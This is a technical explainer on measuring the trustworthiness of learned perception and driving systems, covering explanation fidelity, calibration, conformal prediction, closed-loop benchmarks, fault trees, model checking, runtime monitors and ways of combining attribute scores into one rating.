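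One proposed remedy, *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026), takes its training examples from a rule-based planner. The planner outputs a path and a record of the constraints and safety checks that led to it. Software converts this record into text, so the explanations in the training data are faithful by construction. But the trained network generates its own text and path, so it still needs a test like the one by Manalu and colleagues.

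*Consistency* means that similar situations produce similar explanations. Explanations can easily be consistent without fidelity. Explaining every stop as "obstacle ahead" is perfectly consistent, even though the car sometimes stops for shadows. High fidelity is more informative, but it shows only that the stated reason was the real one, which could still be a bad reason to brake.

### Complete logs

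Máté and colleagues list audit-trail completeness and logging coverage as measures of accountability. A high score means that investigators can reconstruct what the system received and did, if the record survives the accident. For a network with two million weights, they could replay the exact calculation and still not know why it missed a pedestrian. Level 4 requires logged reasons, but if a driving model's written reasoning has little influence on its path, even a complete log will contain the wrong reasons for the path it took.

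Whether a log is complete also depends on its purpose. A list of commands and sensor readings may be enough to determine who was driving, but someone assessing a safety monitor also needs to know whether each failure was a false alarm or a miss.

### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

Researchers can test interpretability by asking people to predict what a system will do. A high score shows that people understand the system well enough to predict it in the situations tested. However, a predictable system can still perform badly, as a car that never brakes would.

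Precise rules can also be hard to understand. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people formal specifications for a robot playing capture the flag. Participants judged whether each specification would keep the robot from harm and let it complete its task, and were right 45% of the time on average. They were biased towards approving specifications, which made them less accurate on the invalid ones.

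The format of an explanation can affect how often people accept bad advice. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people directed a simulated car through a city with advice that was wrong about 30% of the time. In the first study, with 30 participants, people accepted wrong advice less often when the explanation was a sentence than when it was a map of important image regions. People did not reliably do best with the format they preferred. In the second study, with 60 participants, choosing formats by preference alone led people to accept more wrong advice than balancing preference against performance did.

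However, Silva and colleagues marked the wrong advice with telltale features, such as a reference to the weather, and trained participants to spot them. The experiments therefore show that format affects how well people notice a known warning sign, but a real network's mistakes do not come with such a sign.

Wang and colleagues more directly studied cars that miss a hazard without warning. In a driving simulator, 48 drivers each experienced six such failures. A quarter of the drivers had no display, and the others saw what the car had detected, its planned path, or both. During a failure, the display could lack a box around the hazard or show the planned path running straight into the hazard.

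| Compared with no display | Trust | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | No significant difference | 0.61 higher |
| Planned path | 15.5 higher | No significant difference |
| Both | 20.8 higher | No significant difference |

In the experiment, showing the planned path made drivers trust the car more, even though it failed in every test event. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully. A further analysis found an indirect benefit: the displays raised drivers' awareness, and greater awareness went with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so those who had just avoided a collision may have rated it higher for that reason. The evidence that such displays make the car and driver together more dependable is therefore suggestive at best.

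Errors in a car's explanations can also make people underrate its driving. In experiments reported in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), people rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, even though it drove the same way.

### Calibrated confidence

Many networks attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each output. These values are *calibrated* if outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value:

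$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Burton includes calibrated confidence among the safety requirements for a learned component. A confidence value can directly affect what the machine does, unlike an explanation for a driver. For example, a car might slow down whenever confidence falls below 0.7.

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Testers sort $N$ predictions into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weight the gaps by the size of the groups:

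$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a network makes 600 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 400 at confidence 0.6, of which 60% are right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.8-0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.6-0.6| = 0.06.$$

All of the error comes from overconfidence in the first group. One remedy Burton lists for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into confidences. If this network has two classes, a constant of about 1.6 lowers 0.9 to the correct 0.8, but it also lowers 0.6 to 0.56, so the ECE falls only to about 0.015.

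A low ECE does not guarantee useful confidence values. The example network is right 72% of the time, so if it reported 0.72 for every prediction, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use those values to tell safer predictions from riskier ones. For an object detector, calibration also covers only the objects it reports, so a pedestrian it misses has no confidence value.

Averages can also hide serious errors in rare conditions. Suppose another network makes 1,000 predictions, all at confidence 0.9:

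| Condition | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 950 | 890 | 93.7% |
| Low sun | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The ECE is zero, although the network is wrong four times out of five in low sun. If low sun becomes three times as common, overall accuracy falls to 82.6% and the ECE rises to 0.074, even though the network has not changed. The test data provide no evidence that the confidences will be right in a new condition, such as fog.

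Perception studies from 2026 show both problems. Herd and colleagues' detector found people in fog at dawn or dusk far less often than its overall detection rate suggests, so anyone who relied on that rate in those conditions would be badly overconfident. The stated confidence of Prince and colleagues' aircraft localisation system was off by a few percentage points even in simulated daytime tests, and the gap may be larger in unfamiliar conditions.

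### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single output with a range or set of outputs that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. For the taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline, a simple version works as follows:

1. Engineers collect $n$ images that they did not use for training, measure the true distances and calculate the size of the network's error on each.
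2. They choose the share of misses they can tolerate, $\alpha$, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. They then take the error in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it $q$.
3. For each new image, the system reports the network's estimate plus or minus $q$.

With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.7 metres, the system reports a range of 0.7 metres on either side of each estimate. The guarantee is

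$$P(\text{true distance lies in the range}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This proof works for any network and any distribution of errors, but a poor network produces a wider range. For a classifier, the same method produces a set of labels, such as "left or straight".

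The method assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new data is equally probable. Independent samples from one unchanging distribution satisfy it. Fog breaks the assumption if the 99 images came from clear days. Successive video frames can also break it, as can a new controller that steers the aircraft to places where the camera sees different views. In Asaadi and colleagues' taxiing experiment, conformal prediction could have widened the slightly too narrow error band to the right size for noon conditions, but it would have given no guarantee for the fog.

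The guarantee is also an average over images. If 95% of images are clear and 5% have glare, overall coverage is still 90% when the ranges contain the true distance in 94% of the clear images but only 14% of those with glare. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 independent calibration images, the true coverage obtained from a particular set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

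Engineers can calibrate each condition separately if they can recognise it in operation and have enough data from it. A range may still be too wide for the controller to steer by, in which case the aircraft loses availability just as it does when a monitor withholds an output. Stricter coverage targets need far more data. To guarantee 99.99% coverage in glare, engineers need at least 9,999 calibration images with glare, and with exactly that number $q$ is the largest error among them. With fewer images, only an infinitely wide range meets the guarantee.

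## From component measures to a verdict on the whole system

A perception network can meet its targets for accuracy, robustness and calibration and still be part of an unsafe car. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its network misses the person in ten consecutive images, and the probability of a miss in any single image is 1%. If a miss follows another miss with probability $c$, the probability of ten misses in a row is $0.01 \times c^9$.

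| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent misses) | $10^{-20}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 |
| 1 (full correlation) | 0.01 |

The network is right on 99% of single images in every row, but the results differ by 18 orders of magnitude. Testers can estimate $c$ only from sequences of images.

Components that work separately can also fail when combined. Yang, Chen and colleagues call this "cross-layer non-compositionality" in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), and trace it to incompatible assumptions, interfaces or constraints. For example, a network might correctly report the distance from the camera to a pedestrian, while the planner treats that figure as the distance from the front bumper, which is 2 metres further forward. Both components would pass their own tests, but the car would stop 2 metres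 too far forward.

### Offline scores and closed-loop driving

In an offline or "open-loop" test, a planner receives recorded data and testers compare its planned path with the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, so its actions change what the sensors record next. Researchers long relied on open-loop scores because closed-loop tests are slow.

Two earlier results reduced confidence in those scores. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that the average distance between the planned and human paths did not correlate meaningfully with closed-loop driving quality. In 2024, Li and colleagues used a small network to match the best offline results on a standard dataset, although its only inputs were the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road ahead.

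Newer offline scores predict closed-loop driving better. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM checks a planned four-second path for collisions, progress and other qualities against recorded traffic. Bench2Drive has the planner drive 220 short simulated routes among vehicles that react to it.

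| Offline measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop score | Planners |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path | −0.36 | 7 |
| NAVSIM, collisions only | 0.45 | 8 |
| NAVSIM, progress only | 0.83 | 8 |
| NAVSIM, total score | 0.90 | 8 |

A perfect result in the first row would be −1, because a smaller distance is better. The ranks in the published table give −0.14, which is even weaker. The 0.90 is encouraging, but with eight planners the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98.

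One planner, SafeDrive, had the best offline scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came fifth in closed-loop tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to penalties for slow driving. Those penalties can explain only part of it, because the scoring protocol they mainly used reports slow driving separately.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives four reasons why offline and closed-loop tests disagree. Offline tests include only situations that the human driver got into, often penalise manoeuvres that differ from the driver's but are equally good, and usually leave out how other road users would react. Closed-loop results depend on the controller, the simulator and chance. The survey recommends using at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

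Offline scores are more useful for comparing versions of one design than for comparing different designs. Researchers at Waymo found that closed-loop failures fell predictably as offline error fell within one family of networks, but not across different architectures. A developer comparing versions of one planner can therefore rely on offline scores more than a buyer comparing planners from several companies.

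### From a system target down to the network

Engineers can also start from the harm and work out how reliable the network has to be. Dong and colleagues do this for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment, then docks by itself.

1. **List what the mission requires.** The vehicle must recognise every asset it has to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from assets and dock safely.
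2. **Look for hazards.** The team used a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which specialists apply guide words such as "no", "too late" and "wrong value" to each part of a system. For the data passing from object detection to path planning, "wrong value" pointed to misclassification as a cause, with collision and failed inspection among the consequences. The proposed safeguards included acoustic guidance.
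3. **Link causes to consequences.** A chain of three intermediate events leads from misclassifying an asset to coming too close to it.
4. **Build a fault tree.** The tree joins several such chains with logic gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough.
5. **Allocate the risk.** Engineers adjust the probabilities at the bottom of the tree until the probability at the top is tolerable.

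The last step needs a target for the whole system. Dong and colleagues suggest using how well human divers or remote operators perform, but warn that data on their performance may be lacking. The following numbers are therefore only an illustration.

Suppose the vehicle is allowed to come too close to an asset in at most 1 mission out of 10,000, and engineers allocate half of this risk, 0.00005, to misclassification. Acoustic guidance corrects 99% of the resulting mistakes, so the network may misclassify an asset in at most $0.00005 / 0.01 = 0.005$ of missions. With five assets per mission, that is about 0.001 per asset. To support this figure with 95% confidence, testers would need the network to classify about 3,000 assets without an error, which would take about 600 missions.

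The calculation assumes that the camera and the acoustic system fail independently. If bubbles disturb both, acoustic guidance might fail in 10% of the missions in which the network makes a mistake. The risk from misclassification would then be 0.0005, five times the target for the whole vehicle.

The detector's published scores cannot go straight into such a tree. Its average precision on test images was 91.7% over six kinds of object, ranging from 84.3% for oil barrels to 99.3% for gas tanks. Average precision summarises detections and false alarms at many confidence thresholds, so it is not the probability of an event. Dong and colleagues instead use the probability of misclassification per input (pmi). They count only the image in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise, to avoid treating successive images of one object as independent trials. Classification is only one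 of the four functions they identify, and they leave measures for the other three (locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them) to future work.

The hazard analysis also shows which errors matter. Training the detector to resist small changes to its input lowered its average precision by 6 percentage points overall, but by 20 points for the docking cage, from 91% to 71%. Because the mission requires safe docking, the overall figure understates the effect on the mission.

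### From the network up to the aircraft

Asaadi and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in 2020, from the taxiing network's outputs to the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. They used a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a model that describes how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. It divides the aircraft's possible true positions into nine intervals, seven of them within the 2-metre limit. The probability that the aircraft is in each interval depends on its previous position, the perception network's previous estimates, the current image and a monitor for unusual images. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven inner intervals. The model also predicts about 2 seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would need to leave the runway after crossing the limit.

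In one test scenario, the model estimated a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within the limit. The team treated the assurance claim as false whenever the probability of being outside reached 30%, a threshold they chose by engineering judgement to avoid both runway excursions and unnecessary stops. The system then converted the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

They compared the model with the perception network's estimates in simulated conditions that were new to both. The first three rows come from one version of the perception network and the last two from another.

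| Conditions | Safe positions recognised: network / model | Violations recognised: network / model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | 85% / 100% | 95% / 100% |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 83% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 87% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 100% / 80% | 1% / 99% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 100% / 98% | 20% / 80% |

In the fourth row, the network almost never detected that the aircraft had crossed the limit. The model detected nearly every violation but raised a false alarm in one in five safe positions. However, the model had an advantage because it used its own image classifier as well as the network's estimates.

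The 30% threshold may also be too high for unfamiliar conditions. Asaadi and colleagues designed part of the model to give every position interval the same probability when the data are unlike its training data. If the whole model did this, the two outer intervals would have a combined probability of 2/9, or 22%. This is below the threshold, so the aircraft would carry on taxiing even though the model's output gave no information about its position.

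### Model checking with learned perception

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability that a system ever reaches a bad state, such as being off the pavement. The software can't analyse every possible image, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities. If $C(s,s')$ is the number of test images with true position $s$ that the network classified as $s'$, the probability of that estimate is

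$$\alpha(s,s') = \frac{C(s,s')}{\sum_{k} C(s,k)}.$$

Combining this table with models of the controller and the aircraft's motion gives a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

A small invented example shows why this is more informative than average accuracy. An aircraft can be on the centreline, off the line but still on the pavement, or off the pavement. On the line, the network is right 95% of the time, and a mistake moves the aircraft off the line. Off the line, the network is right 90% of the time, which returns the aircraft to the line, but a mistake takes it off the pavement. The probability of leaving the pavement within 100 steps is 38%. If accuracy off the line were 50%, that probability would be 91%, but accuracy over all images would fall only from about 95% to 93%, because the aircraft is rarely off the line.

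The results depend on how well the table represents the network. A single table for all weather spreads the errors evenly over time, but in practice they may cluster in one foggy run. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore builds a separate table for each environmental condition.

A guarantee also requires the model to include everything the real system might do. According to *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), some earlier methods assumed this. The paper proposes models that are deliberately pessimistic about perception and evaluates them on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking.

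*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a check after the calculation. It builds the model from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee, and then tests whether the guarantee holds in the environment where the system is deployed. Any such method seems to need this check, since a table made from clear-weather images provides very little information about how the system will perform in fog.

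### When one model perceives and plans

All of these methods measure an intermediate value, such as a distance or an object's class. End-to-end designs lack such values. A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks, can be an end-to-end design.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that designers restore the intermediate values. In their architecture, the foundation model helps build an explicit description of the surroundings instead of controlling the machine directly. The description includes objects, positions, uncertainties and a way to report "unknown". Other software can then check the description and any plan based on it.

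Each component also has a contract, much like Burton's safety contract, and engineers have to check that the contracts are compatible. If the perception component's contract guarantees an error below 1 metre and the planner's requires one below 0.5 metres, the combination fails even if both components satisfy their contracts. If a retrained component satisfies the same contract as before, developers may not have to verify the whole system again.

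During operation, a *Simplex* architecture limits what the foundation model can do. A monitor checks for violated assumptions and approaching danger, and switches control to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, because the model can output any movement but the machine carries it out only if the monitor allows it.

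The monitor has to intervene early enough. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so switching controllers 20 metres from a pedestrian is too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also notes that stopping can itself be dangerous for robots that are balancing or carrying a load. And if the monitor relies on the foundation model's description of the scene, it cannot react to a pedestrian the description omits.

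Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda, not an experiment, and list the accuracy of these descriptions among the open problems. Their approach would make it possible to apply component measures again, but it may lose some of the performance that leads developers to use a single model.

### One score for several attributes

A buyer comparing two robots may have separate figures for safety, availability and transparency, and want one number. *Model-based Trustworthiness Evaluation of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (Zahid, Bucaioni and Flammini, 2024) reviews 44 studies on autonomous production systems. Fault trees, Petri nets and Markov models were among the most common tools, but few studies attempted integrated measures.

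Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, describe how one might build such a measure. They concede that trustworthiness can't be "measured" in the strict sense, which requires a reference quantity of the same kind, but argue that each of its attributes can be placed on a scale. Their method has four steps:

1. Arrange the attributes in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the top.
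2. Choose a numerical evaluation for each attribute at the bottom.
3. Convert every value to a common scale from 0 (the property is absent) to 1 (fully satisfied).
4. Combine the values, taking account of what stakeholders consider important.

The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. Suppose two delivery robots have the following scores:

| | First weights | Second weights | Robot A | Robot B |
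|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50% | 70% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Availability | 30% | 18% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Transparency | 20% | 12% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Total with first weights** | | | 0.750 | **0.795** |
| **Total with second weights** | | | **0.810** | 0.757 |

Robot B wins with the first weights and robot A with the second. No test of the robots can settle which weights are right.

The ranking also depends on the conversion to a common scale. Suppose robot A has 10 harmful contacts with people per million kilometres and robot B has 30, and the safety score falls linearly from 1 at no contacts to 0 at 100, which gives the scores in the table. If the score instead reaches 0 at 50 contacts, robot A gets 0.80 for safety and robot B gets 0.40. With the first weights, robot A now ranks higher, by 0.700 to 0.645. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues) compares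 combining attributes to combining "oranges and apples", and a common scale doesn't remove that problem because its end points still have to be chosen.

A weighted sum also lets high scores on some attributes offset a poor score on another. On the original scale, a third robot with 50 harmful contacts per million kilometres would score 0.50 for safety. With perfect scores for availability and transparency, its total under the first weights would be 0.75, the same as robot A's, although it hurts people five times as often.

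Mattioli and colleagues object to the weighted sum for another reason: it treats the criteria as independent, although they often interact. They suggest the *Choquet integral*, which gives weights to combinations of attributes as well as to single ones. For two attributes with scores $x \le y$, it is

$$x + \mu\,(y-x),$$

where $\mu$ is the weight of the higher-scoring attribute on its own. With $\mu = 0.3$ for either attribute, scores of 0.5 and 1 give 0.65, while two scores of 0.75 give 0.75. An ordinary average would give 0.75 in both cases, so this version rewards balance.

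However, somebody has to choose these weights, and six attributes require 62 of them. In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues described the combining step as "work in progress". A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), bases this step on tropical algebra, in which taking a maximum or minimum replaces ordinary addition. Taking the minimum prevents a good score from making up for a bad one, but stakeholders still have to agree on the scales.

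### Minimum thresholds

Setting a minimum score for each critical attribute is one way to stop strengths from hiding failures. If robots must score at least 0.80 for safety, only robot A passes, whatever the other scores are.

Benchmarks for driving often use multiplication for a similar purpose. The NAVSIM total for one scene is

$$\text{collision} \times \text{road} \times \frac{5\,\text{time to collision} + 2\,\text{comfort} + 5\,\text{progress}}{12},$$

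where each term is a score from 0 to 1. A crash for which the planner is responsible normally makes the first factor zero, so good progress can't compensate for it in that scene. But the published score is an average over many scenes. A planner that crashes in 2% of them and is perfect in the rest still scores 98%. The rule disqualifies the scene but not the planner.

Closed-loop scores involve similar choices. In Bench2Drive, hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.50. Under one of its two protocols, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.70, so two of these penalties multiply it by 0.49 and lower it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

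### Grades for robots

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, proposes six levels, instead of a numerical score, to describe how strong a claim the evidence supports for a particular robot, task and environment.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim of trustworthiness for deployment |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within physical limits, under constant human supervision |
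| T2 | Selected skills, with runtime monitoring and a person ready to take over |
| T3 | A complete task in validated conditions, including recognising when to ask for help |
| T4 | Several tasks, and foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
| T5 | Trustworthiness maintained while tasks, models and conditions change |

Assessors consider task capability, safety, system assurance, evidence and how the operator manages deployment. The least adequately supported safety-critical dimension limits the overall level, so a very capable robot with poor monitoring may remain at T1. Assessors can lower the level if evidence expires, monitoring stops working, an incident remains unresolved or the robot's configuration changes.

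This cap addresses the main objection to weighted sums, but it discards a lot of information. If all five dimensions are safety-critical, a robot at T4 on four of them and T1 on the fifth gets the same grade as one at T1 on all five. The first may need only a better monitor, while the second needs years of development.

Grades also can't be compared out of context. An industrial robot that performs one movement inside a fence might reach T4, while a household robot with far greater abilities stays at T2. The proposal is explicitly not a certification scheme. Each field would first need a profile that sets numerical thresholds, required safeguards and test scenarios, so two robots graded T3 under different profiles may have met very different requirements.

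### Profiles instead of totals

Another option is to publish the separate results and any minimum requirements without a total. Mattioli and colleagues suggest radar charts for comparing systems this way, but note that the charts don't show how attributes affect one another. Wang and colleagues also want driving benchmarks to display the separate scores prominently, because SafeDrive's total hid the difference between its safety and its progress.

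If one robot is at least as good as another on every attribute, a profile is enough to choose between them, whatever the weights. When each robot is better on some attribute, the buyer has to make a trade-off, which a weighted total would hide. A total is most defensible for ranking systems that have already met the minimum for every attribute, as in a purchasing decision.

Anyone who publishes a total score should also report how easily the ranking changes with the weights. If the weights for availability and transparency stay in a ratio of 3 to 2, robot A overtakes robot B once safety has more than about 59% of the total weight.
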